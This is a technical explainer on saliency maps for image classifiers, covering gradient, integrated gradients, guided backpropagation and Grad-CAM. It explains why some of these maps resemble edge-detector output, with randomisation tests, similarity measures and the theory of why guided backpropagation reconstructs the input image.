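# Saliency maps that resemble edge detectors, and how image structure confounds them

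## What are saliency maps and edge detectors?

A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each pixel of an image by its importance to an image classifier's output. An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph or scan and returns a label, such as "tiger cat" or "malignant". Engineers use saliency maps to find out why a classifier makes mistakes, and medical imaging researchers present them as evidence that a classifier has detected the disease and not something incidental. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) describes them as routine in mammography classification, where readers take a bright patch over the lesion as a sign that the malignancy score is based on the cancer.

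An edge detector is older and much simpler. It is a fixed filter that marks where brightness changes sharply in an image, and it needs no classifier or training data. Yet Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that some saliency maps look strikingly like its output. If a filter with no access to the classifier can produce nearly the same picture, the saliency map may reflect the photograph more than the classifier. Whether it does depends on how each kind of map is produced, which in turn depends on what a classifier computes.

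### From pixels to a score

An image classifier receives an image as an array of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour image. Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, which process the array in layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. Each filter produces a new array, called a feature map, with large values where the local pattern matches the filter. The first layer of the network in Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applies 96 such filters, each 7×7 pixels, to a 224×224 colour image. The numbers in a filter are called weights, and training sets their values.

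A ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows the convolution. It applies the function $\max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Many networks also pool, keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Later layers take the earlier feature maps as input, and the last layers output one number per class.

A classifier gives each class $c$ a score for image $x$, called the logit $S_c(x)$, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. The softmax then turns logits into probabilities, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$. Saliency methods usually work on the logit because the probability of "dog" goes up when the score for "cat" goes down, even if nothing about the dog has changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) encountered this problem in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* while generating images to maximise a class score.

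The same paper sets out the idea behind most later methods. If the logit were a linear function of the pixels, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the size of the weight $w_i$ would measure how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any particular image, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$. Each derivative measures how fast the logit rises as pixel $i$ gets slightly brighter and the other pixels stay fixed. Together they form the gradient of the logit with respect to the input. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes this gradient in a single backward pass from the logit to the image.

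### The saliency methods

The simplest saliency map is this gradient, $\partial S_c / \partial x$. Simonyan and colleagues take its absolute value at each pixel and, for colour images, keep the largest value across the three channels.

Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the image, pixel by pixel, to give $x \odot \partial S_c / \partial x$. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) justifies the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In a linear model the estimate is exact, since pixel $i$ adds $x_i w_i$ to the score.

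Both methods have trouble with functions that flatten out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a toy network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but all the climbing happens before $x = 1$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives no credit to the only input there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, typically all black, to the real one:

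$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy network, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient along the path is ½ and the distance is 2, so the input gets a score of 1, which is the entire change in output. In general, the pixel scores sum to the difference between the output at the image and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

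Two other methods leave the image out of the multiplication and alter the backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus's DeconvNet runs a network in reverse, from a chosen activation down to the pixels. It puts values back at the positions where pooling found its maxima, applies a ReLU, and then applies the flipped filters. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this matches ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLUs. Backpropagation lets a signal through if the value that entered the ReLU on the forward pass was positive. DeconvNet ignores that value and lets the signal through if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), demands both. Four units with made-up numbers cover the possible cases:

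| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value that entered the ReLU | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal arriving on the way back | −4 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Gradient passes on | −4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| DeconvNet passes on | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues got cleaner pictures by blocking signals from units that lower the activation under study. They also noted that neither DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient.

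Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early, at the last convolutional layer. For each feature map $A^k$ in that layer, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the logit's gradient over all $Z$ positions to get a weight, then add up the weighted feature maps and keep the positive part:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

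The Grad-CAM map is coarse, with only 14×14 cells for the VGG network used. Guided Grad-CAM stretches it to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map, which supplies the fine detail.

SmoothGrad is an add-on to gradient-based saliency maps. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observed that the gradient can change sharply between images that look identical to humans, so they average the map over $n$ noisy copies of the image $x$, computing $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x + g_j)$, where $M$ is any gradient-based map and each $g_j$ is an independent sample of Gaussian noise. They saw little improvement beyond about 50 copies.

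To display any of these arrays as an image, someone has to choose how its values map to colours, and Smilkov and colleagues found that this choice matters a good deal. Taking absolute values hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. A map can also come out almost entirely black unless the few most extreme values are capped, and they found that capping at the 99th percentile was enough.

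### Edges on a patch of nine pixels

Irwin Sobel and Gary Feldman presented their edge filter in 1968. It consists of two 3×3 grids, or kernels, which OpenCV's *Canny Edge Detector*, a tutorial for an open-source vision library, prints as

$$K_x = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 0 & +1 \\ -2 & 0 & +2 \\ -1 & 0 & +1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad K_y = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & -2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ +1 & +2 & +1 \end{bmatrix}$$

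One kernel responds most to vertical edges and the other to horizontal ones, as Fisher, Perkins and colleagues explain in *Sobel Edge Detector* (2003). Take a patch with a vertical step in it, dark on the left and lighter on the right, and a patch with no step at all:

$$\text{step} = \begin{bmatrix} 10 & 10 & 60 \\ 10 & 10 & 60 \\ 10 & 10 & 60 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \text{flat} = \begin{bmatrix} 60 & 60 & 60 \\ 60 & 60 & 60 \\ 60 & 60 & 60 \end{bmatrix}$$

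To apply $K_x$ to the step patch, we multiply each kernel entry by the pixel value beneath it and add the products. The left column gives −(1+2+1)×10 = −40, the middle column gives 0, and the right column gives (1+2+1)×60 = 240, so $G_x = 200$. With $K_y$, the top row gives −90 and the bottom row gives +90, so $G_y = 0$. The edge strength at the central pixel is therefore $\sqrt{G_x^2 + G_y^2} = 200$. Both kernels give zero on the flat patch, as they would on any flat patch, whatever its brightness, because the entries of each kernel add up to zero.

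Sliding the kernels along a longer strip, where every row is 10, 10, 10, 60, 60, 60, gives 0, 200, 200, 0 for the four inner pixels. The result is a bright line two pixels wide on a black background, located where the brightness jumps.

The Canny detector, which John Canny developed in 1986, blurs the image slightly, computes the same kind of edge strength, and thins each line by keeping only the pixels where the strength peaks across the edge. It then accepts the remaining pixels above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and accepts those in between only if they connect to a pixel above the upper threshold.

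This arithmetic doesn't use a class, a label or a network. A photograph's edge map therefore stays the same whether a classifier answers "cat" or "sofa", and even if the classifier is retrained or deleted. A convolutional layer does the same multiplying and adding, but training sets its numbers, whereas Sobel and Feldman chose theirs by hand.

People use the word "gradient" for two different quantities. Sobel's gradient measures how brightness changes from one pixel to the next. The gradient in a saliency map measures how the logit changes when a pixel gets brighter. In a photograph of a perfectly blank wall, Sobel's gradient is zero everywhere, but the logit's gradient can still be nonzero.

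### Plausible is not the same as faithful

A saliency map is plausible if it looks like a sensible explanation to a person. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies every region that substantially influences the output, and no other region.

A saliency map can be plausible without showing what the classifier relies on. For example, a hospital might send patients with suspected cancer to one scanner, which prints a small tag in the corner of every image. A classifier trained on the hospital's archive could do fairly well by detecting the tag. If it did, a heatmap that highlighted the tumour would look right to a radiologist but misrepresent how the classifier works.

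Detecting this requires changing the image. Jaheen filled in each lesion from the surrounding tissue, measured how far the malignancy score fell, and compared that with the change from filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The classifiers depended less on the lesion in dense breasts than in non-dense ones, which the heatmaps alone could not have shown. Plausible maps also don't guarantee that a model behaves well. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studies explanation-guided learning, which constrains a model's explanations during training. In its controlled experiments with shortcuts (cues like the scanner tag), more plausible maps did not imply less reliance on the shortcut, and better-behaved models did not necessarily have more plausible maps.

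### The randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require knowing what a correct map looks like. It compares a trained network's map of an image with the map from a network of the same architecture that lacks what the first one learned. In one version, the experimenter replaces the trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network, in one layer at a time, or cumulatively from the logits down towards the image. In the other, the experimenter shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The new network can do this only by memorising them, and it does no better than chance on new images. The experimenter then compares the two maps by eye and with measures such as the rank correlation between their pixel scores. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the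 network learned. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed in this way. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since a method that returned new random noise each time would also pass.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports saliency maps that pass the randomisation test. Randomising the classifier's head and final stage turned its maps of signing hands into a nearly uniform field, with no trace of the hand. The paper also tested the trained model, where deleting pixels in the order of their Grad-CAM scores lowered the predicted probability about 2.6 times faster than deleting them at random. This second result is more direct evidence of faithfulness, though Sundararajan and colleagues had warned that a model's score may also drop because an image with altered pixels is unlike anything in the training data.

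### Image, model, map, viewer

The worry about edges comes down to a small causal picture:

image → map ← model

A saliency map depends on both the image and the model. The image properly affects the map through what the model computes, but it can also affect the map directly, because a saliency method's own arithmetic can carry shapes from the image into the map whatever the model's weights are. Gradient × input, for example, multiplies the gradient by the image itself. The viewer sees the map and the image but not the model. When the map traces the outline of a bird, the viewer sees that it matches the image and credits the model, although the outline could have come directly from the image. This is the input-structure confound. The image shapes the map whatever the model does, so a map can look right, or stay the same when the model changes, even if the model contributed little.

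Two kinds of control can separate the influence of the image from that of the model. Both keep the image, but a model-free baseline, such as an edge map, removes the model, and a randomisation test changes it. Jaheen used both to find out why saliency maps pick out lesions less well in dense breasts. A filter that marks small bright spots without using a classifier did 0.44 bits worse in dense breasts (one bit is a factor of two in how strongly a map favours the lesion over the rest of the breast), so part of the problem was in the images. But the gap for occlusion maps, which record how far the score falls when a blurred window covers each part of the image, was 0.83 bits larger than the filter's, and Grad-CAM maps from randomised networks showed no gap.

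## How alike are saliency maps and edge maps?

A single figure by Adebayo and colleagues made the problem widely known. It shows saliency maps for three photographs, computed from Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The maps for each photograph include the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, and appear next to the output of an edge detector. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked most like the edge detector's output, and without labels a reader might struggle to tell which of these images came from a neural network.

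### Scoring the resemblance

Adebayo and colleagues also scored the likeness with two measures from image processing. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, slides a small window (5 pixels wide in their code) over both images and compares what lies under it. For two windows $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, the score is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

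where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

The other measure uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), where "gradient" has Sobel's meaning, a change of brightness from pixel to pixel. The software divides each map into cells of 16×16 pixels and records how much brightness change runs in each direction within each cell. It then joins each map's histograms into one list and computes the Pearson correlation between the two lists. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which applies the same measure to newer methods, describes it as structural similarity at the level of local gradient orientations. Shifting a line by a few pixels within its cell may not change the score much, but turning it from vertical to horizontal changes the score a lot.

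Guided backpropagation and its variants were the closest to the edge detector by SSIM. To get a baseline for unrelated maps, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise. The average SSIM was 0.00027 and the average HOG correlation was −0.0016. Two maps of uniform noise had a HOG correlation of 0.078, so this measure also stays low when the maps share no structure.

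Noise is a weak baseline, though, because any two renderings of the same bird share its outline, and HOG responds to outlines. SSIM is exactly 1 when both windows are the same flat shade, so large black backgrounds shared by two maps raise their score regardless of how similar the birds are. *Playing the network backward* leaves SSIM out of its randomisation tests for a related reason. It cites a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity scores can stay deceptively high after randomisation, because structure from the input and the scale of the activations both survive it. A high score therefore shows that two maps look alike without identifying the cause.

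### An image with only its edges left

In a companion experiment, Adebayo and colleagues kept the method the same but multiplied each image, pixel by pixel, by the output of an edge detector before giving it to the network. This set the image to zero wherever the detector found no edge.

The strip from the previous section has brightness 10, 10, 10, 60, 60, 60. Sobel's filter gives 0, 200, 200, 0 for the four inner pixels, or 0, 1, 1, 0 after scaling. Multiplying these scaled values by the pixels' brightness gives 0, 10, 60, 0. The step remains, but the flat stretches on either side turn black. In a photograph, the same operation removes clear sky, plain walls and smooth shading.

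The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed. If they had been tracking a broad patch of colour that the classifier used, removing the patch should have changed them, so the experiment is decent evidence that the maps mostly show edges. It is much weaker evidence about whether they reflect what the model uses, because the same trained network processed both versions of the image. If that network relied on outlines, a faithful method would highlight the same outlines in both versions.

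### The bone-age radiograph

Another pair of maps came from the same image but two versions of a network. Adebayo and colleagues trained an Inception v4 network to predict children's ages in months from several thousand X-rays, which came from a contest run by the Radiological Society of North America. They made a guided backpropagation map for one X-ray, replaced every weight in the network with a random number, and made the map again. They could see no difference between the two maps.

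The second network had learned nothing about bones, but its map also had the crisp lines that could lead a radiologist to think the first network was using the right structures.

An earlier version of the paper said that guided backpropagation was completely invariant to randomising the weights, but Adebayo and colleagues withdrew that claim in a note on their code page. The map is invariant to the weights of the higher layers, those nearer the logits. It becomes distorted when the randomisation reaches the lower layers, although the map from a fully random network still looks a lot like the input image. The bone-age pair comes from one X-ray, and after the correction it is better read as an extreme case than as the typical one.

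### Earlier signs

Researchers who worked through the backward pass could see some of this before 2018. Samek, Binder and colleagues pointed out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015, published in a journal in 2017) that DeconvNet uses the image only through the classifier's output and the pooling layers, which record where each maximum was. They checked this on a handwritten-digit network with no pooling layers. The DeconvNet maps no longer adapted to the particular digit, even when the digit was slightly rotated.

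They also objected to judging a heatmap by how neatly it covers the object. Suppose a classifier calls a digit a 3, and the heatmap highlights the whole 3. The same strokes occur in an 8, and the two digits differ in the gap on the left of the 3, where an 8 has ink. The heatmap therefore doesn't explain why the classifier chose 3 over 8, even though it looks sensible.

As an objective test of heatmaps, Samek and colleagues replaced small squares of an image with random values, starting with the squares that a heatmap ranked highest, and measured how fast the class score fell. The score fell clearly faster with DeconvNet's ordering than with a random one. But a random ordering uses no information about the image, and they did not test an edge filter, so DeconvNet could have done better just by finding the busy parts of the picture.

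In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, got closer to the edges themselves. They built eight versions of the backward pass, varying how it treats pooling and ReLUs, and compared the pictures. The extra ReLU on the way back, which DeconvNet and guided backpropagation have and the plain gradient lacks, turned out to be necessary for recovering the edges of the image. (Their own preferred design, DeSaliNet, applies the same double condition at each ReLU as guided backpropagation.)

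They then tested whether the picture depends on the neuron it is supposed to explain. They ran an image forward once and stored which ReLUs were on and which positions won in each pooling layer. Keeping these fixed, they started the backward pass from the most active neuron, from another neuron chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of neurons. The results barely differed, particularly for deep layers. The stored information, which records positions and signs but not strengths, determined most of the picture. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared this with a familiar fact about the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. The edges of the image are still recognisable if the strengths of the waves are scrambled but their phases, which fix where the crests fall, are kept.

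Gradient maps and DeSaliNet could still find the foreground object, though changing the class neuron could not make them pick out a different one. Mahendran and Vedaldi fed saliency maps into GrabCut, a program that cuts an object out of its background, and measured intersection over union, which is the area that both the program and a human annotator marked, divided by the area that either of them marked. With the network AlexNet, gradient maps scored 57.1%, DeSaliNet 55.6% and DeconvNet 48.3%. A fixed blur, which used no network, scored 46.3% in place of a saliency map. The comparison did not include an untrained network, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from training and how much from the photographs.

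### A filter that subtracts the neighbour on the left

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) also made the direct comparison with an edge filter, in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. Their very simple filter subtracts from each pixel the value of the pixel on its left. On the strip 10, 10, 10, 60, 60, 60 it returns 0, 0, 50, 0, 0, with the only response at the jump from 10 to 60. It does not detect horizontal edges.

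They put the filter's output for three images beside guided backpropagation maps from a trained VGG-16, another standard classifier, and the two looked very similar at first glance. On a closer look, they found that guided backpropagation left out some patches of background, while the filter marked every horizontal change of brightness.

The missing background shows that training affected the map. When VGG-16 had random weights, guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the image. Nie and colleagues also proved that the method approximately recovers the input in a small random network. With trained weights, some of the detail disappeared. To find out which layers were responsible, they loaded the trained weights up to a given layer and left the later ones random. Once the convolutional layers had their trained weights, the map was almost the same whether the final, fully connected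 layers were trained or random. This agrees with the correction that Adebayo and colleagues made to their own result.

The class also has little effect on what the trained network filters out. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues measured the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen logits. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps differed far less between logits than gradient maps did, in trained and random networks alike. A guided backpropagation map for "tabby" is close to the map for an unrelated class in the same photograph. A reader may learn something from it about which patches get through the convolutional layers, but not why the network predicted "tabby".

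This result is in some tension with the 2016 work, in which even the plain gradient seemed to depend only weakly on the chosen neuron. The two findings may be compatible, because Mahendran and Vedaldi judged by eye. A gradient map looks like a noisy cloud over the main object. Its individual pixels can change a great deal, which a distance measure detects, while the cloud stays in the same place.

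### What follows from looking alike

A saliency map can look like an edge map and still depend on the model. If a classifier relied on outlines, a perfectly faithful map of it would consist of outlines. So although an edge detector ignores the model, we can't conclude that guided backpropagation does too just because its output looks similar.

The damage that the resemblance does is to the map's value as evidence. Let $E$ be the observation that a map shows clean outlines of the object, and $M$ the hypothesis that the map depends on what the model learned. Bayes' rule gives

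$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(\neg M \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid \neg M)} \cdot \frac{P(M)}{P(\neg M)}$$

An edge detector can easily produce such outlines without any model. If $E$ is about as likely whether or not $M$ is true, the first fraction on the right is close to 1, and seeing the map should barely change the viewer's opinion of $M$. A viewer who thinks only a trained classifier could have drawn the outlines takes $P(E \mid \neg M)$ to be tiny, and so treats a good-looking map as strong support for $M$. Confirmation bias can also lead people to give too much weight to a map that agrees with what they expected.

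The randomisation test supplies the evidence that looking can't, and it works just as well for maps that look nothing like edges.

Whether a saliency map looks like an edge map is separate from whether it depends on the model. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAMS, a method that searches for a small set of pixels sufficient to preserve a model's output when distorted or blurred content replaces the rest. The search scores each candidate mask by running the model on the altered image, and different architectures often lead to different masks. If a classifier needed only outlines, its mask could look like an edge map and still depend on the model. Conversely, a fixed blur in the middle of the frame, like the one Mahendran and Vedaldi used as a baseline, looks nothing like an edge map but stays the same whatever the model.

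### Which methods failed

The 2018 result covers particular methods, and people sometimes stretch it to saliency maps in general. Setting the methods beside the fixed blur makes the pattern easier to see:

| Map | Resembles an edge map? | Response to randomised weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | Strongly | Ignores higher layers, distorted by lower ones | Fails |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Strongly | Ignores higher layers | Fails |
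| Integrated gradients | In part | Depends on how one compares the maps | Mixed |
| Gradient | Noisy | Changes | Passes |
| Grad-CAM | No, coarse patches | Changes | Passes |
| Fixed blur | No | None, as it uses no model | Fails |

Guided Grad-CAM fails although Grad-CAM passes because its fine lines come from guided backpropagation.

An earlier workshop paper from 2018, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), made a broader claim. It reported that networks with random weights give explanations similar to those from trained ones, and it did not limit this to guided backpropagation. The researchers randomised Inception v3 from the top layer down and averaged the rank correlation between old and new maps over 200 images. For the gradient and integrated gradients, the correlation fell at first, then held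 fairly steady as the middle layers were randomised. They conjectured that low-level features dominate the maps and that the architecture does much to determine those features even without training. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* superseded this paper, answered criticism of it by Sundararajan and Taly, and separated the methods that pass from those that fail. The earlier results are still a reason to treat a pass as a matter of degree, because a gradient map changes when the weights do but can keep much of its pixel ranking after the upper layers are randomised.

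Newer methods still have this problem. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) includes a randomisation test of SplitLRP, which passes relevance scores back through a network after splitting it into two parts. Randomising the weights in the last three layers of VGG-16 barely changed the maps, with a HOG correlation of about 0.99 and a rank correlation of about 1.00. Those three layers turn VGG-16's image features into class scores, so a map that barely changes when they are randomised can hardly explain why the network chose one class over another.

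## Why does guided backpropagation redraw the image?

Nie and colleagues proved in 2018 that guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input photograph in an untrained network. Their proof uses a network with random weights, made up of one convolutional layer with a ReLU and a fully connected layer that outputs the logits. This network has learned nothing about cats, so if its saliency map shows a cat, the cat must come from the photograph.

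### A map made of filters

Divide the image $x$ into overlapping patches $y_1, \dots, y_J$, each the size of a filter, and write every patch and every filter as a list of $p$ numbers. Filter $w_i$ responds to patch $y_j$ with the product $w_i \cdot y_j$. The ReLU sets negative responses to zero, and the last layer adds up the rest, with a weight $v_{ij}$ for each filter at each position:

$$S_c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{ij}\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot y_j)$$

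Each class has its own set of weights $v_{ij}$. On the way back, $v_{ij}$ is the signal that arrives at the ReLU, so patch $y_j$ contributes this piece to the map:

$$m_j = \sum_{i\,:\,w_i \cdot y_j > 0} h(v_{ij})\, w_i$$

For the gradient, $h(v) = v$. Guided backpropagation also discards negative signals, so it uses $h(v) = \max(v, 0)$. We get the full map by placing each $m_j$ where its patch came from and adding the values where patches overlap.

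This sum consists of filters and doesn't include the pixel values. The image affects it only by determining which filters are active, meaning that they respond positively to the patch. That is enough to redraw the image, because every active filter points partly in the same direction as the patch.

### Eight filters in a plane

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, illustrate this with eight weight vectors in two dimensions. Suppose the vectors have length 1 and are spaced 45 degrees apart, and the input points along 0 degrees. Only three vectors have a positive dot product with the input: (1, 0) at 0 degrees, (0.707, 0.707) at 45 degrees and (0.707, −0.707) at −45 degrees.

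Now suppose the backward signals for these three are +1, −1 and +1. The gradient is

$$(1, 0) - (0.707, 0.707) + (0.707, -0.707) = (1, -1.41)$$

which points about 55 degrees away from the input. Guided backpropagation drops the term with the negative signal and gets (1.71, −0.71), which is only 22.5 degrees off. Zheng and colleagues measure this with input alignment, the cosine similarity between a map $R$ and the image:

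$$\alpha(R, x) = \frac{\langle R, x \rangle}{\lVert R \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. Here it rises from 0.58 to 0.92.

Three signals can have eight combinations of signs. The gradient averages to zero over all eight, because each combination has an opposite that cancels it. The guided backpropagation result averages to (1.21, 0), which points in the same direction as the input. A real layer has many more filters, and adding up their contributions averages over the signs.

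### The formula, and what it assumes

Nie and colleagues draw every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. Each filter then has a part that points along the patch and a part that points across it. The part across is as likely to point one way as the other, so it averages to zero. The part along the patch is positive for every active filter, by definition. The average contribution is therefore

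$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_i\,\mathbf{1}(w_i\cdot y_j>0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

What happens to this average depends on the signals that multiply it. In the gradient, the signals $v_{ij}$ average to zero, so the image cancels out and mostly noise remains. In guided backpropagation, only the positive signals survive, and the average of $\max(v_{ij}, 0)$ is $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$. With $N$ filters,

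$$m_j \approx \frac{N c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}$$

The class has disappeared from the formula, so the map is about the same for every logit.

Nie and colleagues state the theorem as $s(x) \approx x$. To get this form, they assume that all patches have the same norm. Dividing each patch by its norm then changes only the overall brightness, and the patches combine to give the original photograph, except at the border, where pixels belong to fewer patches. Photographs don't satisfy this assumption, so the map actually recovers each patch divided by its own norm.

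Dividing by the norm can change the map a lot. If we lengthen the strip from the first section at both ends, a long row of 10s meets a long row of 60s. With three-pixel patches, the formula gives 1.73 deep inside both the dark and bright stretches, because dividing by the norm removes the difference in brightness. Around the jump it gives 1.73, 1.32, 0.86, 2.25, 1.86, 1.73. So even with random filters, the map is a uniform grey with a dark line next to a bright line, which is close to an edge map. The result depends on how the software codes the pixels, though. Subtracting 35 from every pixel turns the strip into −25s and 25s, so every patch has the same norm and the formula returns the original step.

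### How many filters it takes

The formula describes an average, so it is accurate only with enough filters. Nie and colleagues give an upper bound of order $p/\epsilon^2$ filters for an error of $\epsilon$. A 3×3 filter on a colour image receives $p = 27$ values, so an error of 0.1 requires at most a few thousand filters, ignoring the factors that the bound leaves out. Each unit in a fully connected layer receives the entire image, which has 150,528 values if it is a 224×224 colour image, so the bound for the same error is about 15 million units.

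This is why Nie and colleagues name local connections as one of two causes of the crisp pictures, the other being the extra ReLU in the backward pass. In their test on a photograph of a tabby cat, a convolutional network with 256 random 7×7 filters gave a recognisable guided backpropagation map, while a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units gave noise. Even when they shrank the fully connected network's input image to 64×64 pixels and increased its hidden layer to 70,000 units, its map was worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

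The bound alone wouldn't predict that last result. The fully connected network had almost six units for every input value, whereas the convolutional network had fewer than one filter for every two values in a patch. Overlap between patches probably compensates for some of this difference. The filters moved two pixels at a time, so each pixel belonged to about 12 patches, and the errors from different patches partly cancel.

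The same argument applies to deeper random networks, because Nie and colleagues show that the signals arriving at the first layer are still approximately independent Gaussians with mean zero. This explains why the random VGG-16 in the previous section produced detailed pictures.

### Why DeconvNet needs max-pooling

DeconvNet also discards negative signals, but it ignores whether a filter was active on the forward pass. It therefore adds up filters pointing in all directions, and in the example with eight vectors, all eight sum to zero. Nie and colleagues prove that DeconvNet produces noise in their three-layer network, as the gradient does.

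Max-pooling changes this because DeconvNet sends the signal for each pooling window back to the position of its maximum, which Zeiler and Fergus call a switch. An inactive filter has a response of zero after the ReLU, so it is rarely the maximum. The signal therefore almost always goes to an active filter, and the switches have nearly the same effect as the missing condition. When Nie and colleagues added one pooling layer to their random network, DeconvNet produced a recognisable cat instead of noise, while the other two methods behaved as before.

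The substitute is imperfect because some active filters aren't the maximum in their window, and an inactive one can be selected if the whole window is zero. Nie and colleagues suggest that this may cause the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet maps.

Springenberg and colleagues had found the same dependence in 2014, which led them to develop guided backpropagation. Their network had no pooling layers, and DeconvNet gave no sharp, recognisable structure for its higher layers. To compare the methods fairly, they added 2×2 max-pooling to the network after training. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, but DeconvNet failed completely without them. They suggested that the pattern of active ReLUs takes the place of the switches. The handwritten-digit network of Samek and colleagues also fits this account. Its filters were trained, so DeconvNet gave average features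 of the digits instead of noise, but the network had no pooling layers to tie those features to the particular image.

Switches and ReLU patterns contain much information about the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained a second network to reconstruct the image from a classifier's output and the switches, the ReLU pattern, or both. With both, the reconstruction error was 15% lower than with the switches alone and 46% lower than with the ReLU pattern alone. A backward pass that uses them therefore has plenty of information for redrawing the image, whichever class it starts from.

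### How training leaves only the edges

A layer with random weights has filters pointing in every direction, so about half of them are active on any patch. In a trained network, many first-layer filters are instead small edge detectors, which, like Sobel's kernels, give roughly zero on a flat patch. The ReLU then blocks the signal, and the flat patch disappears from the map. Nie and colleagues use the term "dead zone" for the set of patches that no filter responds to.

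On a patch that contains an edge, the active filters are themselves edge-shaped. The map is a sum of filters, so it shows edges there. Training therefore both removes the flat patches from the map and supplies the edge-shaped filters that fill the others.

Later layers remove more. In the partly trained VGG-16 from the previous section, the map lost more patches with each further convolutional layer that had its trained weights. Nie and colleagues also did the reverse, giving random weights to a single layer in an otherwise trained network:

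| Layer with random weights | Guided backpropagation map |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | Blurry |
| A middle convolutional layer | Sharp, with much of the background |
| A late convolutional layer | Sharp, without the background |

The early layers therefore had the most influence on how the map looked. These layers respond to edges and simple patterns, which occur in photographs of almost anything.

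Zheng and colleagues found which layers remove which parts of the picture. They started the backward pass from a middle layer, using that layer's own activations as the signal, so that the layers above could not remove anything. For a photograph of a bird, this recovered the branches in the background but not the colours, so the lower layers must have removed the colour and the higher layers the background.

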